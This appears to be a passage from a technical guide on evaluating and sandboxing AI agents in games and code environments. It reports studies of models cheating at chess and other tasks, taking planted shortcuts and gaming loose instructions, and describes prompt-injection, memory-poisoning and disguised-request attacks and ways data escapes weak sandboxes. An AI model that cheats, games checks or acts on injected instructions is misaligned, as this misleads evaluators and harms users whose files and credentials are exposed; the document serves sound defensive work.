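Each model had up to 100 actions per task. The researchers read the result from the game's own variables and calculated progress as:

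progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

If a task is to collect 20 coins and the agent never holds more than 8, its progress is 40%. Progress always stays between 0% and 100%, and the agent succeeds if it reaches the target. An agent that loses the game can start again with its remaining actions and keeps its best score.

| Player | Keyboard and mouse: progress | Success | Named moves: progress | Success |
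|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 19.4% | 39.3% | 20.6% |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 15.9% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 14.1% | 30.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 12.9% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 36.1% | 16.5% | – | – |
| OpenAI Computer Use | 35.8% | 16.5% | – | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.1% | 12.4% | – | – |
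| Gemini 3 Flash | – | – | 41.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 40.6% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 37.4% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | – | 36.0% | 16.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | – | – | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| Human novice | 64.1% | 55.3% | – | – |
| Human expert | 82.6% | 77.1% | – | – |

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the table is weak evidence of how well current agents play. Each of the two human scores also comes from only one person. The comparison between interfaces may stay useful for longer because it holds the model constant.

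Claude made 1.0 point more progress with named moves, while Seed-1.8 made 0.8 points more with keyboard and mouse. To see how much scores vary by chance, Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each interface on Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average, was between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

The difference between two single runs includes the chance variation of both. If the runs have standard deviations a and b, the standard deviation of the difference is √(a² + b²), which is about 0.9 points for Qwen3-VL-235B and 1.6 for Qwen3-VL-30B. Chance is usually an unlikely explanation for a gap only when the gap is about twice this standard deviation, or roughly 1.7 to 3.1 points here. If Claude and Seed-1.8 vary as much as the Qwen models, their gaps are too small to show that either interface is better. Claude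 completed 35 tasks with one interface and 33 with the other, and Seed-1.8 completed 34 with each.

The repeated runs support this. Over ten runs, Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 30.9% progress with keyboard and mouse and 30.7% with named moves, and Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 30.4% and 30.1%, respectively.

With both interfaces, the models were weakest at long, open-ended tasks and at games that depend mainly on timing, such as *Breakout*. In *Flappy Bird*, two nearly identical screenshots can require different actions, because flapping slightly too early or too late makes the bird crash. With a named move such as `flap`, the model doesn't have to find the right key, but it still has to choose the right moment.

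Ouyang and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models without pausing the games while the models computed. Each step took 2.4 to 6.4 seconds, and progress was between 32.9% and 34.0%. This is slightly higher than in the paused test, but the same 100 actions covered much more playing time.

### Memory and invalid actions

A longer memory had different effects with the two interfaces. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-235B with no record of its previous steps, and with a record of the last one or two, including the screenshots, reasoning and actions.

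| Steps remembered | Named moves: progress | Seconds per step | Keyboard and mouse: progress | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.5 | 30.3% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 30.1% | 6.8 | 29.0% | 10.1 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 8.6 | 28.7% | 12.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a past action such as `action_jump` still makes sense later, while a click at position (512, 384) means little unless the model also works out what was there. This is plausible, but the gain of 0.6 points with named moves could easily be due to chance, and even the loss of 1.6 points with keyboard and mouse might be. The extra time is more certain. Remembering two past steps made each new step take over 50% longer with named moves and almost 80% longer with keyboard and mouse.

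The harness also counted invalid actions. Some responses contained no usable tool call, often because the model's reasoning ran too long and the harness cut it off. Others contained an action outside the permitted controls, such as a mouse click in a keyboard-only game or an unlisted move called `craft_a_workbench`.

On average, 0.8% of actions were invalid. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Seed-1.8 had rates of 0.0%, and no model exceeded 0.4% with keyboard and mouse. GLM-4.6V (8.3%) and Qwen3-VL-30B (2.7%) had the highest rates, both with named moves, mostly because of missing or unfinished tool calls. Named moves therefore didn't make the output format easier for weaker models.

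These rates also show that badly formed actions explain little of the failure. Claude's actions were essentially all valid, but it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. An invalid-action rate only measures whether a model keeps to the permitted controls, so a model can score well on it and still make bad moves, such as walking the character off a cliff.

### What each interface can reach

Since GameWorld found no clear difference in performance, a builder can choose mainly by the work involved and the possible harm.

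Named moves make logs easier to read. `weapon_fire` has a clear meaning, whereas a left click could fire a weapon, open a door or buy something. A builder can also remove a move by deleting its entry from the list. But people have to write the list for each game, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a limitation of their method. The agent can't use any part of the game that the list leaves out, even if a person could reach it with one key.

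A single name can also cover several effects. If `interact` presses E, and E both starts a conversation with a shopkeeper and confirms a purchase, a builder who wants to block purchases can't rely on the name alone. They have to check what E does in every part of the game where the agent might press it.

Keyboard-and-mouse control needs no new list of moves for each game, which is why Lumine, Game-TARS and SIMA 2 all use it. It also lets an agent act outside the game. If someone runs a game on a personal laptop with an email program open in another window, a model with a full keyboard can press Alt+Tab to switch to that window, then write and send a message. With a mouse, it may only need to click the window to switch. Text on the screen can also influence the model, so a prompt injection in another player's message could lead it to do this.

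Limiting the available keys helps prevent unwanted actions. Sano and Itoga's 20 Minecraft controls don't include a key for opening the chat, so the agent can't send messages or type slash commands. SIMA 2's 96 keys cover most of a standard keyboard, so it would need other restrictions. The check for forbidden keys should apply to the final key presses, as in GameWorld, because an agent that switches between levels of action could otherwise press a forbidden key through a general command.

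A list of allowed keys can't control what a permitted click does, so the safest way to give an agent a keyboard and mouse is to run the game alone on a separate or virtual machine, with no other accounts signed in and no saved payment method. The agent can then use everything on the screen without reaching anything that matters outside the game. For a single game with a small set of moves, a list of named moves is usually worth writing, especially if the agent will play with strangers or use an account that can spend money.

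## Setting a game's clock and checking its results

An agent's score in a game depends partly on whether testers make the game wait while the model computes and on what they count as success. In one experiment, the same agent completed 62.1% of its tasks when the game waited and 39.8% when it didn't.

### Tasks from Grand Theft Auto V

That experiment comes from *GTAGym*, in which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks based on *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game of driving, flying and crime in a fictional city. They divided 75 of the game's missions into short stages, which they turned into 150 tasks. In 103 of these, the agent moves through a 3D world. The other 47 test aiming, using images from the game.

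The 3D world is a reconstruction the researchers built with Babylon.js, software for showing 3D scenes in a web browser. Their own program stores the position and speed of every car and person, so another program can check whether the agent succeeded. For the aiming tasks, it checks whether a shot lands inside an area marked on the image.

The agent receives a screenshot and replies with key presses and mouse movements. It chooses how long to hold each key, up to one second. The game then pauses until the next reply, a method called *paused inference*. An agent gets up to 300 turns for a task in the 3D world and 20 for an aiming task.

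The best of six models was GPT-6-Astra, running in the Codex harness, with 70.9%. Three experienced players averaged 89.8%.

| Type of task | Number | GPT-6-Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a place | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Moving through buildings | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimming, diving and boats | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Following someone | 6 | 94.4% | 100% |
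| Sniping | 23 | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| Shooting | 24 | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| Driving to a place | 20 | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Intercepting a vehicle | 13 | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Evading pursuers | 16 | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying | 8 | 8.3% | 45.8% |

People also failed more than half of the flying tasks, so the agent's low score there is partly due to the difficulty of the tasks. The gap between the agent and people is larger in evasion. The interception score is the least certain because it varied widely across the agent's three runs.

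Chen and colleagues also identified the first mistake in each of 565 runs by the six models. In 63.2% of cases, the model had pressed a key for the wrong length of time or in the wrong direction, or had failed to adjust as the situation changed. In the rest, it had misread the screen or planned badly. A walking character can recover from such errors by stopping and turning around, but a plane that descends too fast for a few seconds crashes.

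Scores in a reconstruction may not carry over to the original game. Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest of the six, completed about 25% of the 103 tasks in the rebuilt world but only 15% of 100 tasks in the real game, where people judged success from recordings. The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap may also reflect differences between the tasks. Training the model on walking tasks in the rebuilt world raised its score in the real game to 23%, which suggests the reconstruction and the game have much in common.

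### The price of shorter actions

The researchers tested four timing settings with GPT-6.1-Sol, another OpenAI model, on the 103 tasks in the 3D world. Turn and token counts are averages per task.

| Longest key press | Game while the model computes | Success | Turns | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Paused | 66.3% | 121.2 | 11.20 million |
| 1 second | Paused | 62.1% | 62.6 | 4.32 million |
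| 2 seconds | Paused | 60.5% | 42.5 | 2.50 million |
| 1 second | Running | 39.8% | 31.8 | 1.83 million |

With half-second actions, the agent gets a new screenshot twice as often and can correct its steering sooner. It completed about four more tasks out of 103, and the largest gains were in following and interception. The increase in input was much larger:

11.20 / 4.32 ≈ 2.6 times as many input tokens

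Token use more than doubled while the number of turns only doubled, because each turn sends earlier history to the model again. Tokens per success rose from 4.32 / 0.621 ≈ 7.0 million to 11.20 / 0.663 ≈ 16.9 million, or 2.4 times as many. Each additional success took about 164 million tokens. Caching would probably limit the rise in the bill. A builder could reserve half-second actions for tasks with moving targets and keep the one-second limit for walking.

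A higher limit can also hurt performance, even though the model can still choose short actions. With a two-second limit, GPT-6.1-Sol held keys for more than one second in two-thirds of its actions, and its success rate fell slightly.

### Which tasks can tolerate delay

When the game kept running, the average task lasted 448.3 seconds of game time and took 31.8 turns:

448.3 / 31.8 ≈ 14.1 seconds per turn

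The agent held its keys for only about 0.9 seconds of each turn. For the other 13 seconds, the game continued while the agent did nothing.

Pursuers capture the agent after three continuous seconds in their field of view, and the agent takes several times that long to respond. When the agent follows someone on foot, it fails if they get more than 20 metres apart, and a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers almost that distance in 13 seconds. Success rates for following, interception and evasion fell to zero.

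The agent's success rate stayed at 100% on walking and indoor tasks and at 93.3% on climbing tasks. In these tasks the character can stand still, and the destination doesn't move. The agent completed 23 fewer tasks overall, and only ten of those 23 involved following, interception or evasion. It had never succeeded at flying, so the other 13 must have been driving and water tasks.

A task can tolerate delay if the chosen action will still be right when it takes effect. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish two kinds of delay:

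- response latency = time of the response − time of the observation
- action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

Action age is the better guide because it includes any wait after the model has answered. In one game of *Snake*, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, but the model took 824 milliseconds to respond. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the same turn led it into a deadly obstacle. Waiting for human approval also adds to action age. If someone takes 40 seconds to approve a click, the click is based on a screenshot at least 40 seconds old.

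Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-Sol with Jev, a fast model that chooses from a list of options, in six types of game. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-Sol did better in five of the six. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-Sol took about 19 seconds to respond and Jev about half a second.

Speed alone wasn't enough, since none of the models tested averaged more than 16.62 points. *Orak* (2025) found something similar in the strategy game *StarCraft*, where GPT-4o took 27.2 seconds per step and GPT-4o-mini took 19.6, but only GPT-4o kept a perfect score on the easy level when the game ran without pausing. All the models failed the hard level in real time.

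A slow model can still help a fast one between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol study Jev's failures, try corrections in paused games, and write instructions for Jev to use later. One was to release the jump button in *Mario* before jumping again. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the final test had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, without any calls to GPT-6.1-Sol during play.

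### Choosing a clock

According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for agents pause the environment while the model decides. Pausing separates decision quality from speed, which is why GameWorld does it by default. With a live clock, the score depends on the whole system, including the network and the provider's servers, so the same model may score differently when they are busy.

Two methods fall between these. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game while the model computes, then advances it by the time the model took before carrying out the action. This requires measuring the model's computing time reliably, and the paper excludes agents whose timings also include queues or network delays. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a "token clock", which advances the game by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. This removes the advantage of a faster server, but it also removes the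 advantage a small model has from writing tokens quickly.

Pausing can also hide movement, because a single still image doesn't show which way a ball is travelling. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) avoids this by letting the game run for 80 to 800 milliseconds before each pause and giving the model three to six images from that period.

Evaluators should test an agent live, on the connection it will use, when deciding whether it is good enough for a live job. They should also test it with the game paused while it thinks if they want to know what the model might be able to do. GPT-6.1-Sol's failure to catch anyone in real time offers little reassurance if faster computers could remove most of the delay.

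### Writing a success condition

A *state check* tests success by reading the environment's own variables. In GTAGym, an agent that has to stop an ordinary vehicle must first hit it in a frontal collision. All of the following must then be true for 1.5 seconds:

- The target is moving at no more than 3 metres per second.
- The agent's car is ahead of the target.
- The gap between the two is less than 2.5 metres.
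- The agent's own car is moving at no more than 4 metres per second.

The agent must meet these conditions before the target reaches its destination. If both happen in the same update of the game, the agent fails.

A check that only tested whether the target's speed had fallen to 3 metres per second could count a failed run as a success. The target might slow down for a sharp corner while the agent did nothing, or the agent might hit the target once and then lose it. This check would have passed one of GPT-6.1-Sol's runs, in which a collision slowed the target to 0.2 metres per second, but the agent's car, still travelling at 37.5 metres per second, overshot it and the target drove on to its destination.

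When the destination is a rooftop, the program checks the character's height as well as their position on the map, so that someone standing in the street below doesn't pass. Checking a car's position only at each update would be too strict, because a fast car might enter and leave its destination between two updates. The program therefore also tests the path between them.

Rewards for partial progress need the same care if they are used in training. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a failed run could earn up to 0.3 points, based on how much closer to the goal the character was at the end. A run that started 100 metres away and finished 40 metres away had covered 60% of the distance, so it earned 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points. A successful run earned 1 point. Any run that used more than 100 turns lost 0.1 points. If the model had been rewarded for every metre walked toward the goal,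 it could have earned points by walking back and forth.

### Four kinds of evidence

Where a program can't read the game's variables, testers need other evidence of success.

| Evidence | What it relies on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The game's own variables | The condition leaves out part of the task, or the agent can change the variables |
| Screen reading | Text or colours in a picture | The software misreads the text, or the text appears for another reason |
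| Judging model | A model's assessment of a recording or description | Something looks like success but isn't |
| Agent's own report | The agent's closing message | The agent is mistaken or claims success anyway |

A game's display can be misleading even when it is read correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment with the dungeon game *NetHack*, in which researchers rewarded an agent based on a language model's assessment of its progress. The agent learned to eat a mould that makes its character hallucinate. The game then displays each monster as a random one that changes at every step, so the agent could appear to have reached its goal when it hadn't.

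The agent's own report is the weakest of the four, and GTAGym does not use it. Testers should still keep it, because if it differs from the state check, one of the two is wrong.

Checking the game's state is usually the best way to verify a result, but the check has to run where the agent can't alter it. An agent with a shell on the game's machine may be able to change the variables that the check reads. GTAGym's agents can send only keys, mouse movements and waits to the game.

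### The chess study

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, told several models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the models entered their moves through a shell, and that some interfered with the game or got outside help. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did so without any suggestion from the researchers, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after prompting.

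*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that o1-preview tried to cheat at chess 37% of the time and R1 11% of the time. Only o1-preview won any games by cheating, in 6% of its trials, according to *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* (Xataka On). The 37% attempt rate is more relevant to safety than the 6% success rate, because a more capable model may succeed where this one failed.

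Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating", arguing that the researchers had given the model a task and a set of possible actions, and it had used them. The model's written reasoning gives this objection some support. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". A programmer testing the software might reasonably change a game file too.

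The objection weakens the claim that o1-preview knowingly broke a rule, but an agent that takes a loosely worded goal literally can still do damage, whatever its motives. People often give agents goals like this, such as getting a set of software tests to pass, and expect them to understand which methods are acceptable.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) later repeated a newer version of the chess test, in which the prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence to refer to showing chess ability against other players. Part of the behaviour in such tests therefore comes from uncertainty about whether outside help is allowed.

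### Cheating at other games

Clearer instructions don't remove the problem. In their own benchmark, Phan and colleagues asked agents to win chess and Go games against another model from a favourable position, and made clear that the agents should play for themselves. They also left a clue to a source of outside help, and counted trying to use that help as cheating, but not merely finding the clue.

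| Agent | Board games with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

A model that rarely cheats at board games may still cheat often at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated every time in five of the benchmark's other nine categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its mathematics tasks. Cheating rates also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, cheated in none of its board games in Claude Code but in 26.3% of them in a general-purpose harness. Kimi K3's rate was lower in the general-purpose harness (13.9%) than in its maker's (30.6%).

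In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts, including hidden solutions and bugs in the rules, in 21 text games. The agents worked with a simulated set of files, so a program could record exactly when an agent took a shortcut, without a judging model. Across 12 models, the average share of three-game sessions in which the agent took at least one shortcut ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

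Agents generally took more shortcuts as the games became harder, for example when *Wordle* allowed fewer guesses. A test that uses only easy games may therefore overstate how honest a model will be on difficult work. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced them but didn't eliminate them. In a series of *Wordle* games where agents kept their memory from one game to the next, an agent that had taken one shortcut almost always took another.

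*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extends the finding beyond games. It points out that the Palisade study and a similar one on tic-tac-toe, *Winning at All Cost* (2025), each used a single toy setting. The tic-tac-toe study described an unwinnable game in text, so it recorded only what models said they would do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used eight settings, including sales and customer service, and every model exploited loose instructions in most of them. In four pairs of related models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often.

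### Keeping the score out of reach

Cheating makes a score an inaccurate measure of an agent's ability, and it also shows how the agent behaves when honest work is difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). NIST, the US standards institute, cites a Scale AI test in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmark answers lowered performance by about 15%, so the earlier score had partly measured the ability to look things up.

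The simplest protection is to give the agent only the actions the game needs. In *Game Arena* (2026), the harness gives the model the chess position and the earlier moves as text, and the model replies with its next move. The model can propose an illegal move, which the harness can reject, but it has no files to edit.

If the task requires a shell, the official copy of the game should be on another machine. For chess, a referee program can keep its own list of moves and replay them from the starting position, so changing the board on the agent's machine would not affect the result. The referee should also control resets. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test in which agents run experiments to work out causes, some agents tried to restart the game after submitting a wrong answer.

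Replaying the moves can't show whether the agent chose them itself, because a move from a stronger chess program is still legal. Testers who want to measure the agent's own play also have to block other chess programs and log the agent's commands. They should say in the prompt whether outside help is allowed, and run a second version where the prompt doesn't mention it and the agent has to use common sense. A prompt that forbids cheating tests whether the agent follows an explicit rule, but people giving agents everyday tasks rarely list everything the agent mustn't do.

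Roth and colleagues report the win rate in games without shortcuts separately from how often agents take shortcuts. This is better than one combined score, but the win rate can still overstate an agent's skill if it takes shortcuts mostly in hard games, because the remaining games are easier than average. Testers can avoid this by comparing agents at the same level of difficulty and counting every game with a shortcut as a failure.

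## Limiting what a model's code can reach

GTAGym's narrow controls give an agent little chance to damage the computer, but an agent that runs code can do whatever its machine allows. The model may refuse to write a harmful command, or a person may refuse to approve it, but neither safeguard is reliable, so developers also limit what the code can reach once it runs.

### What models refuse and what they run

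*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested attacks on six models running in two code-interpreter agents. Open Interpreter passes the model's code straight to the computer's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden operations and then runs it in a sandbox. The 57,000 tests covered 25 risky scenarios, such as reading sensitive files, with 30 versions of each.

After each test, a program inspected the sandbox for changed files and new processes, because an agent can apologize and run the code anyway. The table gives the averages for requests in ordinary language. In the remaining tests, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

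| Kind of attack | Where the harmful instruction enters | Succeeded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A forged record of earlier conversation | 73.3% | 12.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | What a tool returns | 71.8% | 12.4% |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request | 59.4% | 14.0% |
| Prompt-based backdoor | The agent's standing instructions | 20.3% | 6.1% |

Ba and colleagues' comparison suggests that OpenCodeInterpreter's design gives only slightly more protection overall than Open Interpreter's, although they conclude that it provides a "safety floor". Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model they ran in both agents, succeeded about 63% of the time in Open Interpreter and 60% in OpenCodeInterpreter. OpenCodeInterpreter's scanning and sandbox helped against memory poisoning, lowering the success rate from 87.1% to 66.9%, but backdoor attacks succeeded more often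 than in Open Interpreter.

These rates overstate the danger in one way, because a successful attack can be as mild as listing the files in a folder. The models are also old. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5-mini, the newest, but still worked 48.0% of the time.

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (July 2026) compared what agents refuse with what they carry out. The researchers first asked for each unsafe operation directly, then presented it as a routine step in software testing, rewording the request if it failed. Some requests contained code and others described the operation in words. A program checked the sandbox's files and command logs for the operation's effect.

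| Agent and model | Request | Refused: direct | Refused: disguised | Carried out: direct | Carried out: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | Code | 17.2% | 2.3% | 79.6% | 96.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | Words | 13.7% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 28.3% | 7.5% | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Words | 33.7% | 6.6% | 61.4% | 86.9% |

Ge and colleagues emphasize the gap between refusals and executions, but it compares refusals of one request with executions of another, so it doesn't mean that agents said no and then acted. More strikingly, both agents carried out most of the operations when asked outright. The figures are rough, since the percentages in the second and third rows appear to come from samples of only 51 and 53 operations. Some operations also have only minor effects, which may make agents less likely to refuse them.

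Another of their tests shows why counting refusals isn't enough. With GPT-4o in a simple ReAct agent, the disguise alone cut refusals from 38.3% to 7.6%. But the share of operations carried out rose only from 60.4% to 61.1%, because most of the requests the agent stopped refusing failed instead.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark. The success rate was 5% to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, and attackers can try as often as they like through a public website or mailbox.

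Resistance to injected text also doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent stored cloud credentials to an outside address. Nothing marked the request as untrustworthy, but a block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer.

### Approval prompts and sandboxes

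Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox in which commands run without approval as long as they stay within set limits. The agent asks for approval only when it needs something outside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

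Sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's interactive terminal sessions now start in this mode. The reviewing model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so an agent that works unattended still needs a sandbox.

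### Seven steps

1. List what the task needs, including the files to read and write, the programs to run, the outside services to contact and the longest reasonable running time.
2. Remove every credential from the places the code can reach.
3. Choose how to isolate the code from the rest of the computer.
4. Give the code only the listed files, as read-only wherever possible.
5. Block all outgoing connections except the listed ones.
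6. Cap running time, memory, processor use, disk space and the number of processes.
7. Test each limit before giving the agent real work.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is an early step because an attacker can't steal a password that isn't there. For services that require a password, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends running a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends the proxy a request without the password, and the proxy checks the request, adds the password and forwards it to the service.

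When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy holds the user's GitHub credentials and adds them to a request only after confirming that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch. The agent can't take the credentials elsewhere, but it can still misuse whatever the proxy permits, such as by pushing bad code to that branch.

Credentials also turn up in ordinary project folders, often in files such as `.env`. Read-only access doesn't protect them, because code only has to read a password to steal it. It is safer to copy only the needed files into a new folder than to share the whole project and try to exclude the sensitive ones.

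### Four kinds of isolation

An operating system's kernel is the central program that controls files, memory and devices. Other programs access these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. The main isolation methods differ in which kernel handles these calls.

Suppose a model's code tries to open `/home/ana/taxes.pdf`. With process restrictions, the computer's usual kernel refuses the request because a rule forbids it. In a container, the same kernel handles the request, but it gives the code a separate set of files in which that path doesn't exist. With a user-space kernel such as gVisor, an ordinary program imitates a kernel and handles most requests itself. In a virtual machine, the code has its own kernel, which looks for the file on a virtual disk.

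| Method | What it shares with the host | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The kernel and the installed programs | Use of files and addresses outside the rules | Almost no speed, but a flaw in the kernel could let code escape |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | Access to the host's files and processes, unless the builder shares them | Little speed, but its strength depends on many settings |
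| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The hardware and limited use of the kernel | Most direct attacks on the host's kernel | Nothing for pure calculation, but opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in the inner kernel from directly exposing the host | Under 125 milliseconds to start and under 5 MiB of extra memory, but more work to set up |

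Anthropic uses three of these isolation methods. gVisor isolates the code that Claude runs on the company's servers for its chat product. Claude Code uses process restrictions, partly because developers can usually judge the commands it asks to run. Cowork, a product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users often can't read shell commands.

A strong boundary doesn't help if the builder shares too much across it. A virtual machine with access to someone's home folder exposes more than a simple container that holds one spreadsheet. The boundary also has to enclose every tool. The Codex sandbox and Claude Code's built-in sandbox both cover shell commands but not connected tools, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file-editing tools also run directly on the host. To confine all of Claude Code's tools, the user has to run the whole agent inside a sandbox, container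 or virtual machine.

Anthropic also found that standard components held up while the software it had written around them failed, so builders should prefer widely used components. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox documentation is rarely detailed enough for anyone to know how far to trust the sandbox.

### Why files and connections need limits together

Limiting which files code can read reduces what it can send out. But if the code can connect to any address, it can still send everything in its working folder, which may be what the user wants to protect.

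Code that has no network connection but can write anywhere on the disk can still send data out through another program. For example, it could add a command to a file that the user's terminal reads when it starts. The next time the user opens a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox, with access to the user's network connection and files. Anthropic therefore says that an effective sandbox needs limits on both network access and file writes.

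Even a short list of permitted addresses can let an attacker take files out. Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload other files to those servers, but into an attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because the address was permitted. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own access token.

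A builder should check what someone could do with each permitted service, such as uploading files, posting messages or asking the service to fetch another page. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software checks only the name of the site a program requests, not the encrypted contents of the request, so code can sometimes use a permitted name to reach a different site.

File limits have a similar weakness. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. The software has to follow the link and then check the real location.

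### A configuration for data analysis

Suppose a shop wants an agent to analyse `sales.csv` and return a chart with a short summary. The harness runs outside a gVisor container and sends the model's scripts into it. gVisor is slow at opening many files, but this job opens only a few. The settings below come from Anthropic's example of a hardened container, except for the time limits and the rule for results, which are added for this job.

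| Permission | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A read-only folder with a copy of `sales.csv` | The code can't change the original or find other files |
| Results | A 500 MB folder, from which the harness accepts only PNG images and plain text | A web page or a spreadsheet with macros could run code on the user's own computer |
| Temporary files | 100 MB, erased at the end | Nothing carries over to the next customer's data |
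| Credentials | None, since the harness keeps the key for the model | There is nothing to steal |
| Connections | None, with all libraries installed beforehand | The code has no direct way to send the data out |
| System rights | An ordinary user account that can't gain extra rights | The code can't change network settings or other system controls |
| Memory and processors | 2 GB, two processors and at most 100 processes | A huge table or a program that keeps copying itself can't freeze the host |
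| Time | 120 seconds per script and 30 minutes per session | An endless loop stops |

*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service and recommends much the same restrictions for data-science agents, including no network access and a memory limit such as 2 GB.

The company that runs the model receives whatever a script prints, even when the script runs in a container. If customers' names must stay private, the shop should remove that column before it copies the file.

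### A configuration for Minecraft

A small virtual machine suits a Minecraft agent that writes its own JavaScript better than a container does, because the agent needs a connection to the game server and other players' messages can influence its code. In this setup, the agent's programs run in one virtual machine and a private game server runs in another, with the harness outside both.

| Permission | Setting | Reason |
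|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Restored from a clean copy before each session | Changes by earlier code disappear |
| Files to read | Node.js, Mineflayer and its documentation, all read-only | A program can't alter the library that later programs use |
| Files to write | One folder for new skills, which a person reviews before the next session | A saved skill outlasts the session that produced it |
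| Connections | The game server's address and port only | The character needs nothing else |
| Credentials | None, since the harness keeps the key for the model | Code that follows a stranger's message finds no passwords |
| Game account | An ordinary player without operator rights | The agent can't change the rules or remove players |
| Saved worlds and resets | Under the control of the people running the server | The agent can't erase the world or reload it to hide a mistake |
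| Memory and processors | 4 GB and two processors, with separate limits for the server | A runaway program can't stop the game |
| Time | The harness ends the whole process after ten minutes | Leftover code can't keep moving the character |

The time limit is a response to the leftover code in Google DeepMind's run. Another reason to isolate the game server, according to Piao and colleagues, is that a crash then can't affect the host or other agents.

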